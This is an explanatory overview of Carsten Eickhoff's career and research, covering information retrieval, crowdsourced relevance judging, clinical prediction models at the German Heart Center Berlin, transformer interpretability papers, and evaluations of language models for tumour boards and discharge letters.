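# Carsten Eickhoff: from information retrieval to medical data science and transformer interpretability

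## Career, laboratory and the route to interpretability

Carsten Eickhoff is a computer scientist whose research covers search engines, medical data and language models. Since 2022 he has been a professor in the medical faculty of the University of Tübingen, where he directs the Institute for Applied Medical Informatics and leads the Health NLP Lab (NLP is natural language processing, the computer analysis of human language). Most of his publications concern either how people find and judge documents or how software might help clinicians, but he has also co-written two papers on how language models work internally. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that one model uses many of the same components for two different tasks. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) traced how early parts of a model pass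 signals to later ones. Both papers list Eickhoff's affiliation as Tübingen's School of Medicine.

The collaboration began at Brown University in Rhode Island, so the address is a little misleading. Eickhoff worked at Brown until 2022. There, he and the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick advised Jack Merullo, the doctoral student who was first author of both papers.

Eickhoff's home field is information retrieval, the study of how to find and rank documents that answer a person's query. Its central concept is relevance, which is how well a document serves the need behind a query. Relevance may depend on more than topic. For example, a specialist's article on diabetes is on topic for a ten-year-old who searches for the word, but it doesn't help the child. Many search systems now score documents with a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, which is a stack of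 layers that pass information between words. Explaining why such a system rates a page highly therefore requires knowing what the transformer computes. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts.

### From Hannover to Tübingen

Eickhoff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a computer science diploma from FHDW Hannover, a university of applied sciences (2005 to 2008), and a master's in artificial intelligence from the University of Edinburgh (2008 to 2009). He then spent five years at TU Delft in the Netherlands on a doctorate in information retrieval under Arjen de Vries, finishing in October 2014 with a thesis on the several dimensions of relevance. A small part of his work was already medical. The Health NLP Lab's publication list includes two papers from 2012 on EmSe, a medical search system for children in hospital.

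From 2014 to 2017 Eickhoff was a postdoctoral researcher in the computer science department of ETH Zurich, where he taught machine learning and retrieval. Medical papers became more frequent in his publication list during this period. In 2016 he published a paper on predicting deaths among intensive care patients and another on feedback in clinical search, and he entered the clinical decision support contest at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. In 2017 his system won BioASQ, a contest in answering biomedical questions, according to *Carsten Eickhoff Is Elected Treasurer Of ACM's Special Interest Group*, a notice from Brown University's computer science department. That year he was also a visiting fellow at Harvard's medical school. His CV lists no project for the visit, and Brown's biographical page, *Carsten Eickhoff, PhD*, describes it as a postdoctoral fellowship.

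Brown hired Eickhoff in 2018. *Carsten Eickhoff, PhD*, a page from the Rhode Island hospital group Lifespan, gives his title as Assistant Professor of Medical Science and Computer Science. He headed the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Brown Center for Biomedical Informatics. His appointment in the computer science department was only a courtesy one, but it made him a colleague of Pavlick's.

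Eickhoff became Manning Assistant Professor, a named professorship honouring Brown's first president, on 1 July 2022, according to the Brown Center for Biomedical Informatics' announcement, *Dr. Eickhoff appointed Manning Assistant Professor of Medical Science* (2022). His CV gives the title for the whole period from 2018 to 2022, but he could have held it at Brown for at most six months, because he joined Tübingen before the end of 2022.

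On that same 1 July he became treasurer of SIGIR, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on information retrieval, for a term that ran to 2025. SIGIR holds six conferences a year, pays for students to travel to them, runs summer schools and gives awards. The treasurer manages the money for these activities and reports on it annually to the association. "I have been attending their conferences for over a decade now," Eickhoff told Brown CS. He took the job in the year he became director of a medical informatics institute, which suggests he had not left the field of information retrieval.

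At Tübingen he holds a professorship in e-health and medical data science at W3, the top grade in the German system. His academic base is the Institute for Applied Medical Informatics, and he is also scientific director of the Medical Data Integration Center at Tübingen University Hospital. Such centres at German university hospitals gather routine care records into a form that researchers can use. The university's directory entry, *Prof. Carsten Eickhoff*, also lists him in the hospital's department for IT and applied medical informatics and in an institute for biomedical informatics that several faculties share. According to Brown, he has founded several health technology companies and sits on their boards.

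In January 2026, the neuro-oncologist Ghazaleh Tabatabai applied to become dean of the medical faculty and proposed Eickhoff as vice-dean for digitalisation and artificial intelligence, a sign of his standing in the faculty. Her application, *Bewerbung für das Amt der Dekanin der Medizinischen Fakultät* (2026), includes the CVs of the whole team. Five weeks later, a membership list dated 16 February, the University of Tübingen's *Fakultätsrat der Medizinischen Fakultät* (2026), still names Sara Brucker as dean and does not include Eickhoff among the vice-deans. The list may predate a decision, so it does not show whether the application succeeded.

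### The Health NLP Lab

On the lab page *Carsten Eickhoff*, Eickhoff says that his methods are meant to improve health and medical care, and that the lab specialises in mining, representing and retrieving large bodies of text. He also belongs to Tübingen's Cluster of Excellence for machine learning in science, a large research programme that extends well beyond medicine.

The lab's doctoral dissertations reflect its shift in interests toward the internal workings of language models. Eickhoff's CV lists thirteen doctoral students, five of whom have finished. Zhizhong Chen's 2021 dissertation covered both mortality forecasting and retrieval systems. Krishna Nand Keshava Murthy (2022) wrote on radiology, and George Zerveas (2023) on ranking documents with language models. The two students who finished in 2025 both wrote on the internal workings of language models: William Rudman on the geometry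 of their representations, and Merullo on "Simple Mechanisms Underlying Complex Behaviors in Transformer Language Models". Merullo is now a research scientist at the company Goodfire.

Four of the eight current students started in 2020 or 2021, before the move to Germany. One of them, Golovanevsky, lists a Brown office in *Michal Golovanevsky* and names Eickhoff and Ritambhara Singh as advisers. So the lab has had people on both sides of the Atlantic for some years. Eickhoff has been an adjunct professor at Brown since 2022, and this post presumably made the arrangement workable, though he does not say so.

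Rudman's work deserves more attention in accounts of how Eickhoff came to interpretability, because Pavlick had no part in it. In 2022 Rudman, Eickhoff and two colleagues published IsoScore, a measure of how evenly a model's word vectors fill the space available to them. Later that year Rudman and Eickhoff wrote a paper with William Jurayj on how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, handles sentences that at first mislead the reader. Rudman and Eickhoff's 2023 paper with Catherine Chen examined the few dimensions of a model's vectors that take unusually large values. None of this is circuit analysis, but it means Eickhoff had a student studying the internals of language models before the first of the two transformer papers with Merullo and Pavlick appeared.

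### Pavlick, Merullo and the turn to mechanisms

Eickhoff and Pavlick first appear together in the lab's publication list in 2019, on a paper about training dialogue systems to maximise mutual understanding. In 2020 they published with Albert Webson and Zhizhong Chen on whether word vectors can separate what a phrase denotes from its political connotations ("undocumented workers" versus "illegal aliens"). Several papers with the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman followed in 2021, on how people and computers build a narrative or an argument. These papers are about language and meaning, and involve no medicine and little search.

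In January 2020, Brown CS's *Ellie Pavlick's Work With Language Acquisition And Information Retrieval* announced two grants to Pavlick and her collaborators, including Eickhoff. One came from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and the other from IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services. The IARPA grant was worth six million dollars, the largest the computer science department had ever received.

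The IARPA project was about search. Pavlick started from the premise that web search works well mainly on questions that huge numbers of people have already asked, and much worse on a specialised collection or a pile of old email. Her team wanted a system that would work across languages, ask the user a few questions to pin down the topic, and then reorganise its whole representation of language around the answers. The DARPA project was about how machines might learn words. The researchers planned to talk to a program in virtual reality, much as adults talk to toddlers, instead of feeding it more text. This was meant to let the program connect words like "plate" or "glass" with the things and actions in view.

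Eickhoff told the department that he approached both projects from the perspective of information retrieval. Researchers in his field, he explained, had spent decades formally modeling the link between a query and its best results, and they cared about "the true underlying intention behind the ill-formed strings of keywords" that people type. That intention is plain in many queries, but finding it in others takes detective work. He said that language technology had become indispensable to that work, but that people and machines still read and write differently, and he hoped the projects would narrow the gap. This is the clearest statement of why a retrieval specialist wanted to work on language learning with Pavlick, though it doesn't mention studying the internal workings of networks.

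Merullo began the doctorate in the same year. On the *About Me* page, which dates from the fourth year of the doctorate, Merullo names Pavlick and Eickhoff as advisers but does not say who supervised what. Eickhoff lists Merullo among his doctoral students. Merullo also worked with Eickhoff outside Pavlick's field, joining him, Rudman and the physician Laura Mercurio on a 2022 paper about classifying irregular heartbeats.

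The first joint paper of Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* (2022), took up the theme of the DARPA project. Merullo, Eickhoff and colleagues tested whether a network can learn affordances, the actions an object supports, just by learning to predict how things move. They simulated pushes and throws of 39 objects in a game engine and trained a transformer to predict each object's next positions. They then froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, on its internal state to test whether it could distinguish objects that roll, slide, stack, bounce, contain things or fit a wrapped hand from those that do not.

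The probes did better on networks that took three-dimensional coordinates as input than on one that took ordinary video, by 4 to 11 percentage points in the full version. They could also pick out stackable objects, although the training data never showed stacking. But an untrained network with random weights also beat the video model on every affordance when it received three-dimensional coordinates. Merullo and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from the form of the input, and that training often, but not always, added to it.

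The next paper moved from simulated objects to a full-sized language model. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze both GPT-J, a language model of six billion parameters trained only on text, and a network trained on images. They connected the two with a single linear layer, which turns the image network's output into vectors that enter the language model where words would normally go, and trained only this layer, on captions. They argued that because a linear layer can do little more than rotate, stretch and combine its inputs, the language model could produce sensible captions only if the two networks had already organised their concepts in similar ways. The captions were about as good as those from systems in which the networks themselves had also been adapted.

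Of the three image networks, CLIP had learned from images with full captions, NF-ResNet from images with category labels, and BEIT from images alone. All three conveyed visual properties such as an animal's size, but BEIT was worse at conveying the exact category, such as whether the animal was a hippo or an elephant. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. The networks supplied different numbers of vectors per picture, from 2 for NF-ResNet to 196 for BEIT, and the researchers lacked the computing power to control for this.

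Both 2022 papers study what a network represents, but neither shows which parts of it produce its output. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, May 2023) takes up that question. It examines models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters and finds that, in tasks such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense, a key step is often the addition of one vector, typically in the feedforward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each word's vector separately). By then Eickhoff was writing from Tübingen. The circuit reuse paper followed later that year and *Talking Heads* in 2024.

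The shift from representations to mechanisms came just as Eickhoff was changing continents, which makes it harder to credit to him. Neither transformer paper specifies in its main text or acknowledgements what each of its three authors did, and no other source describes Eickhoff's contribution. The remaining evidence is circumstantial. Pavlick is the last author on both papers, a position that usually goes to the senior author in this field, and Eickhoff is the middle author. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues thank the members of Pavlick's LUNAR Lab at Brown and acknowledge a training grant from Brown's institute for brain science. In the circuit paper, they thank several people for feedback, including Eickhoff's student Catherine Chen.

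Some evidence suggests that his part was more than a formality. Pavlick (2024) named Eickhoff alongside Merullo and Qinan Yu in slides for a talk on how language models represent abstract functions. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick also published a paper on factual recall in 2023 without him, so advising Merullo did not make him a co-author of everything Merullo wrote.

Eickhoff's own interest in interpretability is easier to see in a paper he wrote without Pavlick. In 2024 Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff published "Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models", which applies the methods of mechanistic interpretability to a search system to study relevance, the subject of his thesis ten years earlier. The lab's 2025 papers include a software framework for similar work on retrieval models and a study of how a ranking transformer implements a version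 of BM25, a classic formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query.

The ten publications that Eickhoff selected for his CV fit this reading. Six are about search or the people who judge its results, two are clinical prediction studies, one presents a transformer for measurements over time, and one, with Rudman, is on the geometry of language models. The selection includes the paper with Chen and Merullo, misdated 2021 instead of 2024, but not the two transformer papers with Merullo and Pavlick. Authorship may explain the omission, since he marks himself as first or senior author on nine of the ten selected papers and is neither on the two missing ones.

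## Studies of how people search and judge relevance

Eickhoff's research on search grew out of his doctoral thesis, *Contextual Multidimensional Relevance Models* (2014). In it he argued that relevance depends on the searcher and the situation, and that a search system should therefore estimate several qualities of a document separately, not only its match to the topic, and then combine them. A page may be on topic but out of date, hard to read, untrustworthy, difficult to obtain, or full of what the reader already knows. Other researchers had described relevance as a composite for decades. Eickhoff tested ways of measuring the parts and proposed a new way of combining them.

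### Children as the test case

Eickhoff's main example was children. At a Dutch primary school, he observed 24 pupils as each searched the web for answers to four questions, ranging from what whales eat to the weekday of the prime minister's birthday in 2011. Two researchers classified each of the 96 sessions. Almost half showed advanced skills, and nearly all the rest were classed as "developing", meaning that the searcher tends to type whole questions and get stuck on complex ones. A pupil's school grade seemed to explain the difference better than age did. Eickhoff also trained a classifier to predict success from features such as grade, query wording and mouse movements, so that a teacher could see who needed help. It identified about three in four of the successful sessions.

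These results support the thesis only indirectly. Eickhoff did not have adults do the same tasks and relied on earlier studies for the comparison. He also measured whether the children found an answer, not which documents they considered relevant, and a child who can't work the search engine may still want the same page as an adult.

EmSe, the search system for the Emma Children's Hospital in Amsterdam, applied the same idea to medicine. Patients could start from a drawing of the body instead of typing a query. EmSe put the hospital's own material and trusted medical sites ahead of the open web, and it explained hard words when the mouse passed over them (for example, "migraine" as "a bad headache"). In March 2012 the team interviewed 11 staff members, who liked EmSe but worried that children might come across topics they hadn't asked about, such as death or cancer.

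Two months later, six patients aged 10 to 17 tried both EmSe and Microsoft's Bing. All six chose EmSe to look up their own illness, even though they rated Bing as easier to use. In half the sessions, the patient mistook suggested queries for search results. Six patients are too few to support much of a conclusion, and some were older than the 8-to-12-year-olds the team had in mind. Eickhoff gives no figures on whether the patients found correct answers.

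### Combining the dimensions

Suppose a system scores two pages from 0 to 1 on relevance to the topic and on suitability for children. One page gets 0.9 and 0.3, and the other gets 0.6 on both. Both average 0.6, although the first page is probably of little use to a child. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0.27 and 0.36, which ranks the second page higher.

The product is the simplest example of a copula, a function that joins separate score distributions into one joint distribution:

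F(x1, ..., xk) = C(F1(x1), ..., Fk(xk))

Here F1(x1) is the share of documents that score x1 or less on the first dimension, and so on for the others, so every dimension is on the same scale from 0 to 1. C is the copula, and F is the share of documents that score no higher than the given values on all dimensions at once. The copula lets researchers model each dimension by itself and then model how the dimensions depend on each other.

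The product copula assumes that the scores are independent. Other copulas have a parameter, θ, for the strength of the dependence. The Clayton copula suits cases where low scores tend to occur together, and the Gumbel copula suits cases where high scores do. For two dimensions, the Clayton copula is C(u1, u2) = (u1^−θ + u2^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ).

Eickhoff ranked documents using the density of a copula rather than C itself. In one version of his method, he fitted a copula to relevant documents and multiplied its density by the product of a document's scores. The density measures how much more common a pair of scores is among relevant documents than it would be if the dimensions were independent. For the two pages above, a Clayton copula with θ = 2 has densities of about 0.35 and 1.45, so the final scores are 0.09 and 0.52, and the balanced page now leads by a wide margin. Another version divides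 the product of the scores by the density of a copula fitted to irrelevant documents.

He compared these methods with products, sums and weighted sums on three collections. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant documents move up the ranking.

| Collection | Dimensions | Best simple method | Best copula method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million blog feeds | Topic, opinion | 0.275 (product) | 0.287 |
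| 339,000 bookmarks | Topic, personal interest | 0.063 (weighted sum) | 0.065 |
| 22,000 web pages | Topic, suitability for children | 0.235 (weighted sum) | 0.200 |

The Clayton copula gave a small but statistically significant gain on blogs. On bookmarks, where Eickhoff used the Gumbel copula, the result depended on the measure, and the weighted sum put more relevant bookmarks in the first ten results. On pages for children, his running example, copulas did clearly worse. Most of these pages scored zero for suitability and the rest took only a few values, so there was little dependence to model.

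Eickhoff concluded that copulas help when extreme scores on one dimension go with extreme scores on another, a property known as tail dependence. He found some tail dependence in the blogs and bookmarks but none in the children's pages. He derived this rule from the same three collections, so it explains those results but still needs to be tested on new ones.

Copulas did better at merging the rankings of several search engines from past TREC contests, with significant gains in 104 of 168 comparisons and losses in 14. On a web search dataset with 136 features per document, the best copula model scored 0.54 on a standard ranking measure, compared with 0.49 for a weighted sum and 0.56 for LambdaMART, a machine-learning method. Eickhoff still preferred the copula in one respect, because people could interpret it, whereas learned rankers "largely remain empirical 'black boxes'". He wrote this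 nine years before his first paper on transformer circuits.

### Paying people to judge documents

Researchers need human judgements to train and test these systems. NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, employs trained assessors to make them. Crowdsourcing, in which many people do small tasks online, paid or unpaid, is much cheaper, but some workers answer carelessly to collect the fee faster.

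In 2012 Eickhoff, Christopher Harris, Arjen de Vries and Padmini Srinivasan published a study that turned relevance judging into a game. A keyword from a document slides down the screen, and the player steers it into one of four buckets: the query's topic, two random topics, or "other". Players earn points for agreeing with each other, and the keywords move faster each round. Players never see the whole document and aren't told that they are judging relevance.

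In the thesis, Eickhoff reports that 795 players made 105,221 judgements, covering 3,200 pairs of topics and documents. A single judgement from the game matched NIST's verdict 65% of the time, compared with 73% for a conventional task. But when the researchers combined all the judgements on a document, agreement rose to 82%. The game owed this accuracy to collecting about 32 judgements per pair, far more than the conventional task. Eickhoff says that at least three workers judged each pair in both versions, but the total of 3,000 conventional judgements he gives is too few for that.

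The game judgements cost $27.74 in total, because players made 84% of them without pay. Players effectively earned 18 cents an hour, compared with $1.80 for the conventional task. Eickhoff also found less cheating in the game, 2.3% compared with 13.5%. However, he counted workers as cheats mainly if they usually disagreed with the majority, and the game rewarded players for agreeing. The study shows that a crowd can reproduce expert judgements of topic cheaply, but it shows little about the other dimensions of relevance, since players only matched keywords to topics.

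Workers acting in good faith can also make mistakes. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2018), Eickhoff tested four changes to a plain judging task, each of which he expected to trigger a known bias. He drew 4,500 pairs of topics and documents from web, news and medical collections and had three workers judge each pair in each of the five versions. This makes 67,500 labels, although the paper reports 135,000.

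| Version | What workers saw | Agreement with NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Topic, title and text | 79% |
| Ambiguity | Extra, uninformative fields, some marked "unknown" | 70% |
| Anchoring | The uninformative fields first, then the title and text | 63% |
| Bandwagon | How earlier workers had voted | 69% |
| Decoy | Three documents to rank, including a poor one similar to another | 71% |

Smaller experiments show how easily this happens. One of the extra fields was a random number that Eickhoff named the "k-Index" without explanation. Workers called 59% of documents relevant when all the extra fields had values, but only 44% when the values were missing. In the decoy test, an irrelevant document came first 12% of the time when the third option was unrelated, and 35% of the time when the third option was a worse document that resembled it.

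The errors also affected the evaluation of search systems. When Eickhoff used the plain labels to rank past TREC entries, the ranking correlated with NIST's at 0.74 to 0.93. With labels from the anchoring version, the correlation was 0.53 to 0.72. LambdaMART trained on the anchoring labels did worse on all three collections than BM25, a word-matching formula that needs no training.

Eickhoff designed the tasks to provoke biases, so the experiments show that these biases can do damage, but not how often they do so in ordinary projects. He suggested examining past labelling efforts for signs of bias and repeating the study in a laboratory. A later paper, *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, offers twelve questions for people who design such tasks. It also reviews studies from 2018 to 2020 and concludes that researchers typically ignored the problem.

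Even without a deliberate bias, paid workers were a weaker substitute for experts in medicine. On the plain task, they agreed with NIST's assessors on 68% to 79% of clinical documents, compared with 81% to 85% of web pages and news. Both groups were judging what somebody else might want, because the needs behind the queries were not their own.

### Watching where searchers look

In *An Eye-Tracking Study of Query Reformulation*, Eickhoff, Dungs and Tran (2015) investigated where people find the new words they add to a query. They recruited 17 students, used seven for a pilot, and analysed the eye movements of the other ten over 30 searches, mostly on biomedical topics.

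Of the words that students added to their queries, 43% had appeared on pages they had opened earlier in the session, but the students had looked at only 21% beforehand. So about half of the words that a study based only on logs would count as possible borrowings were probably coincidences. In one of the clear cases of borrowing, a student with no medical training, asked about aspirin and heart disease, read a paragraph about prostaglandins and then added "prostaglandin" to the query.

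Eickhoff and colleagues also found that students spent an average of 218 milliseconds on each query word on a page and 58 on each of the other words. The gap remained when the researchers compared words of similar length or difficulty. This is weaker evidence that reading shapes queries, because the "query words" included terms the student had already typed, and people naturally look for the words they are searching for.

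Eye trackers are expensive, so the researchers repeated the experiment with mouse movements, using 137 online workers and 500 searches. The signal was much weaker, with the cursor resting on query words for 135 milliseconds and on other words for 130. Still, when they used cursor traces in a further experiment to reorder a commercial search engine's suggested queries, the suggestions people chose moved nearer the top (from 0.76 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 means always first). The researchers tried many combinations of settings for the model and kept the best, which may have inflated that result.

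The study deals more with which words people choose than with why they reword a query at all. In *Patterns of Search Result Examination*, another eye-tracking experiment, Abualsaud and Smucker found that people tend to reword a query when none of the results they have looked at is relevant. Search pages have also changed since 2015. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, found that searchers still scan the ordinary links in familiar patterns but engage significantly more with AI-generated content.

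### Learning from clicks

The students and online workers all searched on assigned topics. To study people with their own questions, Eickhoff and four co-authors used data from Trip, a search engine for clinical research that almost only health professionals use. In *TripClick* (Rekabsaz, Lesota and colleagues, 2021), they released logs of about 5.2 million clicks from 2013 to 2020, covering 1.6 million sessions and about as many distinct queries. Earlier test collections for health search had human judgements for only a few dozen queries.

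They used these logs to build a benchmark of 1.5 million medical abstracts and 692,000 queries, with clicks replacing human judgments of relevance. The simpler of their two methods counts every clicked document as relevant and every document ranked above it as irrelevant, assuming that people read down the list and skip what they don't want. In one sample entry, somebody searched for "risk of cancer from diagnostic x-rays" and clicked the eleventh result, a paper on chromosome damage, so the method marks the ten results above it as irrelevant. They may be irrelevant, but the searcher may also have read some of them before or never looked at them.

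The other method divides the number of times people clicked a document by the number of times it appeared in the results for a given query. This reduces the effect of one stray click, but the method needs queries that many people repeat, so Rekabsaz and colleagues applied it only to queries that occurred more than 44 times.

Neither method corrects for people's tendency to click more on top-ranked results. Eickhoff had noted in the thesis that children often click high-ranked results that are irrelevant. People also click before they read, so a click shows that a title looked promising, not that the paper helped. Good papers that the search engine failed to find get no clicks at all.

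These problems affect the benchmark's main result. Rekabsaz and colleagues found that neural ranking models beat older methods by a large margin, especially on frequent queries, where one neural model scored 0.266 and BM25 scored 0.199. But the neural models were both trained and tested on clicks, while BM25 had no such training. Some of their lead may come from predicting what Trip's users click, which can differ from what they need.

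*Enhancing Healthcare Search Intent Recognition with Query Representation Learning and Session Context* (2026) describes a system that uses search logs to learn what health searchers want, by grouping queries that lead to clicks on similar documents.

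## Studies of patients, clinical text and health chatbots

Eickhoff has worked with patient records as well as TripClick's logs of clinicians' searches. The two clinical studies he selected for his CV came from a collaboration with heart surgeons in Berlin.

### Predicting complications after heart surgery

Intensive care produces more measurements than staff can easily follow. *Machine learning for real-time prediction of complications in critical care* (Meyer, Zverinski and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to predict three complications of open-heart surgery from those measurements: bleeding that requires a second operation, kidney failure that requires dialysis, and death in hospital. Alexander Meyer, a heart surgeon and computer scientist at the German Heart Center Berlin, conceived the study with Eickhoff, its senior author.

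The researchers started from 47,559 intensive care stays between 2000 and 2016. They gave the network 52 inputs, including age, the type and length of the operation, blood pressure, laboratory results and urine flow. Every 30 minutes during the first 24 hours after surgery, the network received the latest values and combined them with a running summary of the earlier ones, so it could respond to trends as well as single readings. The researchers left out drug prescriptions and orders for blood transfusions because the network could have learned from these to detect the staff's suspicions instead of the patient's condition.

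All three complications are rare, so the researchers paired each patient who had one with a randomly chosen patient who did not, which left 11,492 stays. They compared the network with a textbook rule for bleeding, a general severity score (SAPS II) for deaths and the standard staging criteria (KDIGO) for kidney failure. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the complication than to a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column comes from 5,898 heart surgery cases in MIMIC-III, a public database.

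| Complication | Share of all stays | Network, Berlin | Reference tool, Berlin | Network and tool, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 4.9% | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.75 and 0.66 |
| Death | 6.2% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.81 and 0.63 |
| Kidney failure | 1.0% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.91 and 0.66 |

The network was clearly better, but the AUCs probably exaggerate its lead. Each reference tool's AUC is the average of its sensitivity (the share of complications it caught) and its specificity (the share of patients without complications it did not flag), which is the result of using a single yes-or-no cut-off. The network's AUC reflects its whole range of risk estimates. In plain accuracy, its lead in Berlin was 17 to 22 percentage points. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the reference tools were not designed for this exact task, but they adapted the tools and believe the comparison was, if anything,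 unfair to the network.

The balanced data also make the alarms look more reliable than they would be on a ward. In the test, 84% of the network's bleeding alarms were correct. But only about 49 of every 1,000 patients in the full dataset needed a second operation. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the network would catch 36 of them and raise false alarms for about 133 other patients, so only about one bleeding alarm in five would be correct. For kidney failure, about 6% of alarms would be correct.

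### Doctors against the network

Two years later, the Berlin group compared a similar network with people in *Deep-learning-based real-time prediction of acute kidney injury outperforms human predictive performance* (Rank, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2020). This network predicted acute kidney injury, a milder and more common problem than the need for dialysis. The researchers counted a patient as having kidney injury if, within a week of surgery, creatinine, a waste product in the blood, at least doubled or urine flow stayed very low for 12 hours.

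They drew on 15,564 admissions from 2012 to 2018 and trained the network on 2,224 of them, half with kidney injury. The network used 96 inputs, this time including drugs that can harm the kidneys, and updated its prediction every 15 minutes. For each of 350 other patients, the researchers picked a moment in the record, hid everything after it, and had the network and a physician each estimate how likely kidney injury was. Seven physicians with experience in heart surgery intensive care each judged 50 patients.

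The network's AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the physicians. It identified 85% of the injuries, while the physicians identified 59% with almost the same specificity. The result surprised Rank and colleagues, who had designed the experiment only to show that the network was no worse than the physicians.

The physicians did nearly as well as the network when the injury (or, for patients without one, the end of observation) was two to six hours away, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.88. At 24 to 48 hours, their AUC was 0.72 against the network's 0.89, and they caught only 39% of the injuries. Early predictions would be the most useful, since they leave time to adjust fluids or stop a harmful drug.

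However, the physicians saw only charts, so they couldn't examine patients or order an ultrasound. The researchers told them that half the patients would develop kidney injury, but their median estimate was only 36%, perhaps because they were used to the real rate of about 10%. Pooling the estimates may also have lowered their AUC, because a cautious physician might say 40% where a bolder colleague would say 60%. On a separate test set with the real rate of injury, the network's AUC fell to 0.85.

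A fairer comparison would ask doctors about patients they are treating. Flechet, Falini and colleagues (2019) had already made such a comparison in five intensive care units, using a different prediction tool, in *Machine learning versus physicians’ prediction of acute kidney injury*.

### From old records to the ward

Both Berlin studies tested the networks retrospectively, on records already collected. They show that the records contained enough information to predict many complications, but not whether staff would have acted on the warnings or whether acting would have helped. The records also reflect the care patients received. If a doctor noticed a failing kidney and prevented the injury, the record contains no complication, and a correct warning counts as a false alarm.

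Even a very accurate model can burden staff with false alerts. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) simulated continuous monitoring on hospital records. With the model that had the highest AUC, 0.96, staff would have had to check between 18 and 564 alerts for each real case. With another model, which had an AUC of 0.92, they would have had to check about two.

In 2018, Meyer and colleagues wrote that they were installing their system in the Berlin unit and would run a trial. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the heart centre had been testing the software in its intensive care units since April 2018, and a new company, x-cardiac, would sell it as two products. Ascenion's *x-cardiac receives EU market approval for its x-c-bleeding product* reports that the bleeding software had been approved while the kidney software was still in development. In a notice from the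 Berlin Institute of Health (2021), Meyer, who helped found the company, called the bleeding product "clinically validated". x-cardiac later announced that University Hospital Freiburg would use it too.

These announcements show that the research was put to use on the ward, but they are not trial results. To establish a benefit, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors received the warnings with similar patients whose doctors did not. Eickhoff also had a commercial interest in the method at the time of the 2018 study, in which he, Meyer and Dina Zverinski declared a pending patent.

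### Suggesting cancer treatments from the literature

At Tübingen, Eickhoff's clinical work increasingly involved language models. One project combined them with search, his original field, to help molecular tumour boards. These panels of specialists study the genetic changes in a patient's cancer and agree on a treatment. Their members search databases and journals by hand for evidence about each mutation, and the whole process often takes weeks.

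Berman, Sundberg Malek and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, tried to speed this up with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and a language model answers with those documents in front of it. Their system worked in four steps:

1. It took the patient's cancer type and a mutation with known clinical relevance, and searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for the two together.
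2. It converted the papers it found into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
3. It converted a question about the best treatment into a vector too, and selected the papers closest to it.
4. It passed the question and those papers to Llama-2-7b, a small language model that a hospital can run on its own computers, and asked for a recommendation with references.

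The design is meant to let the model draw on papers it never saw in training and let a doctor check the sources. However, 17% of the references in the 40 answers did not exist, and board members judged 87% of the articles irrelevant to the case.

The board members also judged the suggested treatments. With automatically written questions, 32% of the suggestions matched the board's own decision, 16% were plausible alternatives and 53% made no sense for the patient. When a clinician wrote the questions, 25% matched and 38% were plausible alternatives, and the share of irrelevant articles fell to 68%.

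Some of the failures came from missing information. In one case, the board chose a drug partly because the patient had already received a related one, but the system had no access to that fact. Berman and colleagues also noticed that the answers often did not follow from the cited papers, and concluded that the model was relying partly on material memorized in training. They suggest using mechanistic interpretability, Eickhoff's other line of research, to understand the role of this material.

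They did not measure whether the system saved time, leaving that question for a later study. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (2026), a review, credits the system with "high sensitivity" and with substantially reducing preparation time, but the original results support neither claim.

### Rewriting discharge letters

When patients leave hospital, they often get a letter written for their family doctor, full of abbreviations and technical terms. Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues (2025), in *What's Going On With Me*, asked GPT-4 to turn such letters into plain German. The study, which they call prospective, involved no patients. Physicians wrote three fictional discharge letters, on high blood pressure, diabetes and diabetic kidney disease, and GPT-4 rewrote each five times.

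The three originals contained 72 facts that mattered for the patient's safety. Half were things to remember, such as avoiding ibuprofen, and half were the reasons behind them, such as the risk to the kidneys. The researchers classified each fact by how GPT-4 handled it in most of its five attempts. GPT-4 conveyed 56 fully and 5 partly, and left out 11. Nine of the 11 omitted facts were reasons. No rewritten letter included every fact from its original.

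Two clinicians also found medical errors in 31 of 787 sentences (3.9%), or about two errors per letter. Of these 31 sentences, 22 were ones where GPT-4 had added information. About 11% of such sentences contained errors, compared with 1.5% of the rest. In one letter, an ultrasound had shown no mass in the pancreas, but GPT-4 wrote that the pancreas had no problems at all. A stricter instruction to add nothing might prevent many of the errors, but it would also remove some useful explanations.

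The new letters were much easier to read. Medical terms appeared in 15% of their sentences, compared with 60% in the originals, and GPT-4 explained nearly all the terms it used. *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up without Eickhoff, tested whether this helped readers understand the letters. Forty-eight actors trained to play patients read both versions in random order and answered questions in their own words. They fully stated 46% of the important facts after reading GPT-4's version and 39% after the original.

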